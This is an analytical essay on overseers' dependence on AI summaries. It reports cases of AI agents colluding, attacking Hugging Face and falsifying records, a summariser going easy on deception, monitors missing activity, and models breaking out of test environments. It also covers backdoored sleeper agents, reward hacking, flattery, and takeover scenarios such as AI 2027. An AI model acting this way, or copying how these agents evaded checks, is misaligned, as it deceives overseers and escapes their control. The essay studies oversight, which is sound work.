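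Showing people the machine's reasons does not reliably prevent undue reliance on it. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not fix this. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce undue reliance when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone. Asking people to commit to their own judgment before they see the machine's also helps.

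Effort matters outside medicine too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work. Checking takes far more work for the safety board than for a radiologist, who can look at the image again in a minute. The board has no time to read its 10,000 reports, and it can commit to its own judgment before seeing the summary only if it has read something else.

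### Training for human approval

In most of these experiments, people chose the errors, but an AI system may also learn to make errors that people find hard to notice. Developers often train models by having people rate answers and then making highly rated kinds of answer more likely. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained small models in this way to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. When evaluators had a few minutes to judge each answer, the training raised the approval rate but did not make the answers more accurate. Although nobody had asked the models to mislead, evaluators became more likely to accept wrong answers, by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

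Those models are now far behind the best, but the pressure Wen and colleagues identified has also affected a widely used product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered users and endorsed doubtful ideas. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened its safeguards against flattery. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that broad summaries have a similar cause, since raters may prefer a confident answer to a carefully limited one, but they did not test this.

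Developers now also train models on tasks that software can mark, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. This avoids relying on a hurried human judge, but it is harder to do for summaries, because no simple test can establish that a summary has left out nothing important. Researchers have also tried to help human judges, for example by having two AI systems debate an answer. Developers have also tested whether their models can deliberately steer people towards bad decisions with misleading advice.

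### From shoppers to overseers

A typical participant in the search experiment finished in under five minutes. Most had probably never had to make a decision about fluoridation, and nobody would ask them to defend their answers. A regulator's staff may spend weeks on a file, can demand further documents and may have to justify the decision in court. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Xu and colleagues found that favourable summaries had more effect on people who knew less about the subject. Trained overseers should therefore resist a slanted summary better than the public does, at least on matters they know well.

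Other differences put overseers in a worse position. Wang's shoppers had only four reviews to read, and the reviews helped correct them when the summary was wrong. An overseer asks for a summary because the record is too long to read, and so may never see the passages that would correct it. Overseers also use the same tool for months. If it has been right on every point they happened to check, they are like the radiologists after the first ten mammograms. Their expertise also does little to help them notice omissions.

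The nearest thing to a test under working conditions comes from medicine. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped prepare real consultations with specialists. The researchers compared doctors' notes with and without this help and found no detectable difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They take this as strong evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt what the chatbot had written. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot was usually right and the doctors copied it. The trial would have needed cases in which the chatbot was wrong to tell these two explanations apart.

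Public inquiries have begun to use AI summaries, but none of these experiments gave trained officials a summary of a record too long to read and compared their decisions with those of colleagues who had a better summary. Such a test would need summaries with known omissions, which no regulator could responsibly introduce into a live case. Researchers could instead use closed cases, where they already know which document mattered.

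## AI summaries in working oversight

Overseers already use AI summaries without such a test. In the best-documented case, in August 2026, three investigators used one of OpenAI's models to read the records of an attack by OpenAI's own agents. AI developers also use models to monitor other models, and British officials use one to sort replies to public consultations. These cases differ in who supplies the summariser and in how easily anyone can consult the records it summarises.

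### The inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its agents could exploit software flaws. It meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. After the first signs of trouble, OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

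OpenAI then let in outside investigators. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their work. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six in all, because the company invited them back twice. METR took no payment, though OpenAI gave the investigators free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

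The investigators were the overseers, and OpenAI supplied both the record and the summariser, its publicly available model GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and nearly all the others ran on an unreleased one.

The record had two main parts. One was a copy of the agents' message board, with 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files, that together made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each showing one agent's actions and reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A transcript of two million tokens has roughly 1.5 million words, which would take a person about 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

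The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading. They ran 12 searches across all the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to warn them. For each stretch of transcript, the model listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents studied the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, then wrote reports. The investigators read many messages and some transcript passages themselves, but their AI agents had usually picked the passages. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

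The agents produced well over a thousand pages of summaries and analysis, more than the investigators could read. For three of the 12 searches, including one for attempts to evade security checks, they had no time to read and use much of the final output.

### Which findings the investigators could check

Some results were easy to test. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the investigators estimated the times with a method that AI agents had largely built. They then asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions and found their estimates were accurate to within a few minutes.

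The agents' motives were harder to establish. The Decoder had reported in July that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues conclude instead that they mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Part of the evidence is an AI classification of 100 agents that joined the attack in its peak hour of recruitment. It labelled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60. The investigators thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Their conclusion may well be right, but it rests partly on labels they had no time to inspect closely.

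### What OpenAI selected

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask for each set of data. OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts on the first visit and about 200 more later. Its staff had chosen these by searching for signs of intrusion.

To test this selection, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the message board. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, but the investigators could find the agent that wrote the message in only three cases. A more thorough search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. The investigators could tell that most of the activity was missing only because they had a second record, the message board, to compare with the transcripts.

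On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler rule that included any agent whose transcript mentioned the message board. This time the investigators' AI agents traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in the set, though some transcripts had gaps.

The wider selection changed the findings. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote on X that the investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified records, that one agent had directed much of the work, and how the projects fitted together. The wider selection may not explain all of this, because by then the investigators also had more experience and could run the model ten times as fast as at the start. Even so, the inquiry shows how much a selection can leave out. If it had ended after two days as planned, the investigators would have missed some of their main findings,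 although their first draft did warn that they could not draw confident conclusions.

### Records that were themselves false

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, the agents had falsified entries recording what happened. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious trial. In their written reasoning, the agents discussed fooling the automatic scorer, not people.

An early search for deception missed the falsified entries, and the search designed to find them still missed several that the investigators knew about. They therefore think the true share is somewhat higher than they found, and they cannot rule out subtler cases. This limits what an overseer can learn by comparing a summary with its source, because a summary can match a transcript that an agent has falsified and still be wrong.

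### A lenient reader

The analysis agents made some plain mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The investigators took some time to notice such errors and expect that others remain.

Wijk and colleagues also noticed a pattern that is harder to correct, which is that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one episode, an attacking agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the episode, it answered that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the submission. The investigators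 warn that their report may therefore be too charitable about the agents' deceptions, or may exaggerate how well the agents worked together.

Laboratory tests have found that summaries can soften their sources, but here the softened passage described the conduct under investigation. This may have happened because the reader and some of the attackers ran on the same model, or equally because any language model tends to take on the outlook of a long text. The investigators describe using only OpenAI's models, so their inquiry cannot distinguish between these explanations. They do not say whether they could have used another company's models. They saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed.

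They believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But nobody could have read the record in six days, so without AI nearly all of it would have gone unread. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", and thinks the difficulty of understanding such incidents is growing faster than AI's ability to explain them. He is well placed to judge, but this is only his impression.

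### The terms of access

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had added, and OpenAI set the dates the inquiry could cover. The terms left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. OpenAI published its own report on the same day. The investigators had not seen it in advance, and their remit did not include checking its claims.

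OpenAI could also remove anything that was not already public. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the investigators' private report, and cut some details of how the unreleased model was trained and used. The investigators also made changes in response to OpenAI's comments on emphasis and tone. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, apart from removals they disclose in the report. Readers would need the unredacted draft to check that statement.

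METR had already published its view of what a thorough investigation requires. The Decoder lists these requirements as the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data. By the third visit, OpenAI had provided the interviews and most of the transcripts. It did not let the investigators run the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the attacking agents, and said its own researchers could not use it either. The agreed questions did not cover the training data.

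Critics online thought the team too small and the scope far too narrow. Some argued that investigators whose future access depends on a company's goodwill are not independent of it, whatever their personal integrity. Others objected to the use of a model that had taken part in the attack, which they thought would be useless if models ever really colluded. One reply was that OpenAI had twice let the investigators come back for more data. Wijk and colleagues praise OpenAI's openness and stand by their conclusions, but they admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. This admission supports the critics' point about dependence on the company's goodwill.

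### Monitoring inside AI developers

AI developers face a similar volume of material every week. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents at a time were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Anthropic's own staff oversee these agents using company-run monitoring systems that read the agents' activity, and the transcripts stay inside the company.

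One system checks every action before the agent carries it out. In August it blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another reads transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. Staff receive about 50 of these. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives the flagged share as one or two transcripts in every 1,000, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. If so, staff receive about one transcript in every one to two million, compared with one report in 50 for the imaginary safety board.

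None of these figures measures how much the monitors miss, so the small number that reaches staff could mean that the agents seldom misbehave or that the monitors seldom detect it. To find out which, someone would have to read a random sample of the transcripts that the monitors did not flag.

A different review at Anthropic did include a random sample. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of harmful biological content. Anthropic afterwards had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent in the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which testers tried to obtain harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 transcripts chosen at random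 from such exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Reading the 30 was a sensible check on the testers, but it could not show whether the model had missed something in the millions of chats it did not flag.

Monitoring can also fail when people disregard a correct warning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated checks on the tasks its models practise on during training. Some of these tasks reward cheating, and staff decide what to do when a monitor flags one. In some cases reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. This is the opposite of automation bias. Workload may have contributed, since by spring 2026 the company was producing these tasks faster than it could vet them.

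A monitor can't help with records it isn't given. In July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests in another organisation's environment. It had monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. It found the incidents in an investigation it began after OpenAI disclosed its own. Anthropic has since added a monitor that blocks attempts to break out of a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It has also extended its after-the-fact review to most other internal use of its agents, and plans an independent review of the incidents with METR. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing its failures, but outsiders know about them only from its account.

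### An index of AI research, rated by AI

Anthropic also uses its models to prepare information for people outside the company. In September 2026 it published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The intended readers include governments and the public, who cannot see the work records behind the index but might use such figures to decide whether AI development is moving too fast.

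The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that 26 per cent of the work had reached level 4 by August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. None had reached level 5. At level 4, Claude "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

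IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic built the index. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal documents and messages written in July and grouped them under 542 headings. Claude then studied how people did the tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model assigned the levels, so Claude was both the subject of the index and its rater.

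The headline figure depends heavily on where the rater draws the line between close human direction and supervision, which is a matter of judgement. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and at level 3 AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. If the rater had moved a tenth of the work across that line in either direction, the headline figure would have been 16 or 36 per cent. The rise since February is probably more reliable than the figure itself, at least if Claude rated both months in the same way, because a constant bias would affect both months.

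According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and plans to let outside evaluators monitor its main measurements. Its earlier evidence was not obviously better. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that in February the company had judged its models' abilities mainly by surveying 16 staff, because the models had outgrown most of its tests. Sixteen people cannot know the details of 15,000 tasks, but an outsider could interview all 16 in a few days and ask why they disagreed.

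### Consult and the human readers

Nobody can say what the overseers in these cases would have concluded without AI, because nobody else examined the same material unaided. Wijk and colleagues might have judged the agents more harshly, or they might have missed the falsified records altogether. A fair comparison group would need to have the same six days, which is too little time to read everything. It might read a few dozen passages chosen at random, and its report might easily be worse.

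The British government has compared Consult, a tool that sorts replies to public consultations, with human readers. The overseers here are the officials who must find out what the public thinks of a proposal. A team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology built the tool, so the supplier is part of the government, not an interested industry. The officials keep the replies and can open any of them. A language model first proposes a list of themes, officials correct the list, and the model then assigns each reply to one or more themes.

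Consult's first live use, announced in May 2025, was on a Scottish Government consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. It sorted more than 2,000 responses to six open questions by theme, and officials also reviewed every response. The government called the differences between the tool's results and the officials' negligible. Its evaluation gave the tool an average F1 score of about 0.76 for individual replies, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of the tool's labels that were correct with the share of the correct labels that it found. The tool and the officials therefore disagreed about a fair number of replies, but this had little effect on which themes were most common.

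That works well enough for reporting what most people said, but less well for finding a lone objection. The officials also worked from a list of themes the model had drafted, so the comparison could not reveal a theme that both the model and the officials had left out.

A later test of Consult used more than 50,000 responses to the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the water industry in England and Wales. The tool sorted them in about two hours for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, or less than two seconds per response, so they cannot have read most of them. The government reported that the tool agreed with human reviewers 83 per cent of the time, while two groups of reviewers agreed with each other only 55 per cent of the time. The low agreement between reviewers suggests that many responses have no single correct label, which makes agreement with a person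 a weak test of accuracy. The department that built the tool also had an interest in the result.

Both evaluations compared labels but did not examine how those labels affected decisions. Ministers usually see a summary of the main themes, and might have chosen the same policy after a much rougher count. Reading a single unusual reply might also have changed their choice, and neither evaluation could detect that.

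## Whether dependence on an AI summariser is the same

Ministers who read Consult's list of themes still make the decision, as a Ming emperor did when a secretary had attached a draft reply to a report. Niu considers the two positions essentially the same. He argues that the ruler keeps *auctoritas*, the right to decide, while *potestas*, the practical capacity to govern, passes to whoever handles the documents. Aghion and Tirole draw a similar distinction between formal and real authority.

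A language model can take over work that Niu traces to officials of three dynasties. It can route reports, as the Tang eunuchs did, and draft replies, as the Ming secretaries did. It can also take part in scoring, which means deciding which answers earn approval, as the chancellor Zhao Gao did at the Qin court in the third century BC. Zhao brought a deer before the emperor, called it a horse, and later prosecuted the officials who had called it a deer. The emperor laughed at the mistake, but the officials learned that they could be punished for contradicting Zhao.

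Developers who train a model on people's ratings can similarly teach it to say what users want to hear, as OpenAI did by accident with GPT-4o. But Zhao Gao punished honesty for his own ends, and the ratings come from people like the readers. A flattering summariser would make a minister's decisions worse by pushing her further towards what she already believed, rather than towards what an intermediary wanted.

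Niu's example for drafting is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which a New York lawyer filed a brief that relied on court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer could have looked the decisions up, and the airline's lawyers soon reported that they could not find them. This is automation bias more than dependence, because checking would have taken him very little effort.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal fits the argument better. The tax authority used an algorithm to pick out claims at high risk of fraud, and it counted dual nationality as a sign of risk. Officials could in principle review any file, but Niu says that in practice they presumed the people it flagged were guilty. Ji complains that research on human oversight concentrates on the official and neglects the person subject to the decision. In this case, parents could have corrected the file if they had known why officials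 suspected them. Still, the algorithm produced a risk score, not a summary, and harsh enforcement rules written by people did much of the damage.

### A count of recorded failures

Niu also tests the argument statistically. If digital administrations absorb their failures quietly, a country should have fewer AI failures on public record as it digitises. The study covers ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. It counts failures using the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports, and measures digitisation using the previous year's score on a United Nations index of online public services. Niu compares each country with itself in other years and allows for a steady trend over time.

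On the index, which runs from 0 to 1, a rise of 0.1 was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance that the database recorded any incident in that country that year. This estimate is not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The estimate from a different method is significant, but that method can use only six of the ten countries, because the other four each had incidents either in every year or in none. With so few countries, the usual calculations tend to understate the uncertainty, and Niu calls the results suggestive.

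The index had no clear relation to the number of incidents per head. Niu concludes that digitisation affects whether failures surface, but not how many there are once they do. He says this comparison covers only years with at least one incident, but his table includes all 80 country-years, and each of the six countries in the other test must have had at least one year without an incident. The comparison therefore seems to have included years with no incidents, which weakens his conclusion.

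The larger difficulty is that the index rates how well people can deal with the government online, for example to file a tax return, and not whether officials read AI summaries. The database also includes failures by private companies, such as crashes of self-driving cars, which better online government services are unlikely to conceal. The United Nations publishes the index only every two years, so about half the annual values must be repeats or estimates. If newspapers everywhere suddenly took an interest in AI in a year when the index happened to be low, a steady trend would not account for it, and the coincidence could look like an effect of digitisation.

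Even a precise estimate would not show why a country records fewer failures. It may have fewer, officials may correct them before they do harm, journalists may have lost interest, or someone may be hiding them. Niu concedes that the data cannot rule out real safety, since a bureaucracy that prevents failures and one that conceals them would both have a clean record. To tell them apart, a researcher would need a count of errors that does not depend on publicity, for example from auditors who recheck a random sample of decisions in each country.

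In place of such a count, Niu offers cases in which harm built up while the record showed little sign of it, including Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. But complaints about Robodebt filled Australian newspapers within months of its expansion in 2016, and ministers ignored them and kept the scheme running until late 2019. A royal commission later found that the original proposal to cabinet had left out legal advice that the scheme would need new legislation, so it was human officials who withheld the crucial fact.

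### The case for cheaper scrutiny

The opposing argument starts from how dependent overseers already are. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, quotes Justice John Paul Stevens as saying, while the Supreme Court was considering a technical dispute about air pollution, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Caputo argues that since the 1880s the work of American agencies has required more and more expertise, and courts and Congress have become less able to follow it. Judges who could not assess the science checked the procedure instead, and the procedures multiplied. One agency recently took three years to change a single number, the limit on fine soot. It had to process 700,000 comments and published a 200-page explanation.

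On this view, an AI summary should be compared with what overseers do now, not with a careful reading of the whole record, which hardly anyone does. A judge may only confirm that the agency answered its critics, and a congressional aide may take the agency's word. Caputo proposes that the aide use an AI system to query the record. The aide could ask which assumptions drive a cost estimate, and how the result would change if the agency gave more weight to future harms. Software could also group the 700,000 comments by issue, which might lessen the effect of the flooding that Wagner describes.

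The same reasoning applies to the safety board. A machine that read all 10,000 reports, even rather badly, would give members a way to question the staff who chose the 200. If the board controlled it, the machine would be a rival source of information, which is what a dependent body most lacks. The board would depend on both the machine and the staff, but it could compare their accounts.

Caputo would also change what judges check when an agency relies on AI. The agency would document how it had tested and monitored each system and obtain independent verification. A court would then presume that the technical part of the decision was reasonable unless a challenger found a specific flaw. He calls this "deference to audit". The court would still depend on someone else's expertise, but that person would be an auditor instead of the agency whose decision it was reviewing. This is an improvement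 only if the auditor is independent of the agency.

The proposal works only if the cost of overseeing government grows more slowly than government's complexity. In the past, Caputo says, it grew at least as fast. He expects AI to change this because checking work generally costs less than producing it and one audit can serve many decisions. He adds that the proposal fails if audit costs rise in step with complexity. People in this debate rarely say what would prove them wrong, as he does here, but nobody has yet measured how fast audit costs rise with complexity.

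The evidence so far is mixed. Checking a stated fact is often easy, as the airline's lawyers found, but checking for omissions is not. In the Hugging Face inquiry, AI made the transcripts searchable but produced more analysis than the investigators could read.

Caputo recognises that an agency could slant a chatbot that explains its proposals, by playing down costs without lying. A tool that belongs to Congress carries a similar risk. He wants it to answer a legislator's questions and also to alert her to rules that might interest her. She decides what to look into when she asks the questions, but the alerts shape what she hears about, which used to be in her staff's power. Niu's fears apply mainly to the alerts and Caputo's hopes mainly to the answers, so both could be right about the same tool.

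### Interests and instructions

Human intermediaries usually want something. Supreme Court clerks want to avoid embarrassment, and Zhang Juzheng wanted his reforms. A language model has no career or property to protect. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) nevertheless proposes treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and companies, because they shape information and decisions on a large scale. It does not claim that they are conscious or persons. The paper is right to separate influence from intention, because a ranking formula can put a report where few people will see it without wanting anything. But calling the system an actor may draw attention away from the people who chose the formula, who are the ones a regulator can question or fine.

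Knowing a writer's interest can even help the reader. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the board learns something from staff who exaggerate because it knows how much they want to exaggerate. A language model's slant may change with the subject or the wording of the request, so a reader cannot easily correct for it. Caputo hopes that training will eventually tie an AI system to an agency's legal duties more closely than pay and promotion tie an official. He admits that the methods are immature and that one of their problems is models that only act as if they had adopted the aims of their training.

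Whoever trains or instructs an AI summariser can change the answers of every copy at once, a power that no patron of human staff has had. James VI had to get his candidates on to the Lords of the Articles one parliament at a time, and some of the men the crown chose later voted against it. In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on unrelated subjects. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's standing instructions. Users noticed almost immediately because the change was so crude, but they would have had much more trouble noticing that a summariser had begun to describe one industry slightly more favourably.

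Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, describes a more extreme possibility in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The head of an AI company might secretly train its models to serve him, and each generation of models might pass this loyalty on to the next. Governments that bought the models would then rely on advisers loyal to an outsider. Most of this scenario is conjecture, but one step has experimental support. Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write flawed computer code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024, and ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour.

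A deciding body that runs the AI summariser itself can protect itself by writing the instructions, keeping a copy and showing them to a critic. It cannot write, copy or show anyone a clerk's private sense of what matters.

### Asking again, and asking someone else

A reader can ask a model the same question many times without giving it access to its earlier answers, whereas a clerk remembers what he wrote and has a reputation to defend. Zyskind used this advantage when he asked each system for a plain verdict in a separate session.

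However, repetition catches only errors that vary from one reading to the next. Suppose a model overlooks a dangerous report one time in ten, purely by chance. Two readings will both miss it only one time in a hundred. But if the model overlooks the report because a mechanic described the fault in slang, a hundred readings may all miss it. In the Hugging Face inquiry, an analysis agent that reviewed another agent's work repeated that agent's leniency. Suppliers also replace their models, so a court that wants to repeat a question a year later may find the model is no longer available.

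The shared memo at the Supreme Court already lets one clerk's mistake reach most of the justices. But the lawyers in the case, journalists and the justices outside the pool still read the papers themselves and can point out the mistake. If they all used the same model, they might all miss the same point. Switching to another company's product may not solve this, since Peters and Chin-Yee found overly broad claims in summaries from several companies' models.

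Shared errors are also easier to correct once someone finds them. Caputo points out that when a court overturns one benefits officer's decision, thousands of other officers, and perhaps that one too, carry on as before. Correcting a single AI system changes every later decision. A common model may therefore be safer if someone checks it for mistakes, though it is riskier if nobody does.

### Speed, volume and lost skill

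Speed solves some of the old problems, because an AI summariser need not hold back one report until another matter is decided, as when news of a famine was held back until the emperor had approved his campaign. Caputo also argues that an AI auditor could examine every case, while people can manage only a sample, and that without one there is often no review at all.

But AI systems are also producing much of the new material that overseers have to read, as the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's internal platform do. Suppose the operators adopt similar agents and the safety board's 10,000 reports become a million. Members who still have time for 200 will see one in 5,000 instead of one in 50. A faster summariser lets them nominally keep up with the reports, but it does not give them more time to read.

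Readers may also lose the ability to check the summaries. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics where doctors had begun to use AI during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, about 28 per cent of the time before the clinics introduced AI and 22 per cent afterwards. The researchers did not assign the examinations at random, so something else may have caused part of the fall. No comparable study has followed officials who read AI summaries for years.

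A minister who relies on human staff may lose the same skills, but her staff keep them. If a machine replaces the staff, perhaps nobody in her office will have read the reports. That removes a safeguard, because people who have seen the record from inside can expose wrongdoing, as Kei Sugaoka did at TEPCO and Frances Haugen did at Facebook. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that officials who might have opposed an abuse of power can't do so once AI systems have taken their jobs, and that the systems may have no good way to report wrongdoing.

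### When the summariser belongs to the overseen party

An AI summariser may be a copy of the system under investigation, as it was for some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. Regulators have had no equivalent of this, though they have long worried about inspectors who used to work for the companies they inspect. The summariser may share the other copy's blind spots, judge reasoning like its own too leniently, or deliberately protect the other copy.

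There is evidence that language models judge their own work too leniently. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues (2024) had models rate summaries of news articles, and the models scored their own summaries higher than human judges thought they deserved. The models could also recognise their own work to some extent, and models trained to recognise it better favoured it more. The investigators at OpenAI could not tell whether a shared model explained the leniency they saw, or rule out deliberate protection.

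An unrelated model is not always the better choice, because it may be weaker or may misread habits of expression that a closely related model would recognise. An overseer who has the resources would do better to use both and check the passages where they disagree, though both may be wrong even where they agree.

### How dependence could lead to catastrophe

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) consider what might happen if nearly every institution, not just one deciding body, came to rely on AI. They argue that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system plotting to take it.

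Their explanation is that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Payments to workers make up about 60 per cent of American national output. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who are willing to carry out orders. If AI systems did the work and a state lived on taxes from AI companies' profits, it would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Citizens could still vote, but companies could use their growing wealth to shape policy and opinion.

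In this account, people would increasingly get their news and analysis from AI systems that choose and interpret it. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to those that did not. People might also stop learning skills that they expected machines to take over, so their ability to check the machines could decline before the machines were very good. Dependence on AI for information would make the loss of influence harder to notice and reverse, though Kulveit and colleagues do not see it as the root of the problem.

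Some steps in this argument are much better supported than others. Historians have good evidence that states often extended rights and schooling when they needed their citizens' money and labour. The connection does not always hold, since Norway stayed democratic after oil made its government rich, although it was already a democracy before it found oil. The claim that AI will replace most human work is a forecast, and the claim that people would then lose control permanently, or even die out, is a conjecture that depends on that forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that this and similar accounts also assume that AI will keep improving without interruption.

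*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies a gradual loss of control as unintentional and as having no single defining agent or event. If that is right, an oversight body that investigates only after an incident could start too late to act.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, describes a faster route. A fictional company, OpenBrain, uses its AI systems to build better ones until its researchers can no longer follow the reasoning of the newest, Agent-4, and rely on an older model to monitor it. After signs appear that Agent-4 is working against them and somebody leaks a memo, a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using it.

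The evidence before the committee is worrying but inconclusive, and a rival Chinese project is close behind. In one ending, the members carry on, and Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself. The committee comes to rely on that successor for advice, and the AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, the members slow down, bring in outside experts and build systems whose reasoning people can read. In both endings, the committee has full authority when it makes this decision, but it has no independent way to find out what Agent-4 is doing.

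Parts of the scenario resemble events in 2026. Developers use AI models to monitor other models, and OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents' attack on Hugging Face. But nobody has observed a model that hid a long-term plan from its developers, built a loyal successor and persuaded a committee to trust it. The scenario is a coherent account of how those steps could follow one another, but that does not make them likely.

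In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise that an AI would slip out of control in this way. They argue that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that it will change society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. Organisations can limit its access, monitor it and build in ways to shut it off, and they will usually want proof that it works before they trust it with anything important.

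Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a widely used American hospital system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer reported good results, but outside researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so part of its apparent accuracy came from doctors who already suspected an infection. Narayanan and Kapoor take such failures as a reason to expect slow and cautious adoption where mistakes are dangerous. The case also shows that hospitals can widely adopt a poor system before anyone outside checks it.

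Their argument is strongest for machines that act by themselves, such as self-driving cars, which a regulator can keep off the road. A summariser can spread with much less resistance, because the official who reads its summaries still signs the decision and doesn't need permission to paste in a file. Caputo reports that American federal agencies have listed more than 3,600 uses of AI and class 445 of them as "high-impact". The list shows that adoption is broad, but not how much the agencies rely on these systems.

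Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society slowly, but they still worry about the concentration of power and think institutions will need deliberate strengthening. Dependence on summaries could therefore become a serious problem even if they are right about the pace of change and no catastrophe follows. Their confidence that people will stay in control would be harder to maintain if a regulator tried to stop using its summariser and found that nobody on its staff could still do the reading.

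## How overseers can check what they are not shown

A regulator that kept a few people able to read its files would still have to choose which files they read. The safety board could check its staff's choice of 200 incident reports without reading everything. It could read a random sample of the other 9,800, listen to someone who wants to prove the staff wrong, hire its own analysts, or obtain a legal right to see the operators' records.

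### Drawing reports at random

Suppose that 30 of the 9,800 withheld reports describe serious incidents. If the board reads *n* of the 9,800 at random, any one serious report escapes with probability 1 − *n*/9,800, and the chance that all 30 escape is very nearly

(1 − *n*/9,800)³⁰

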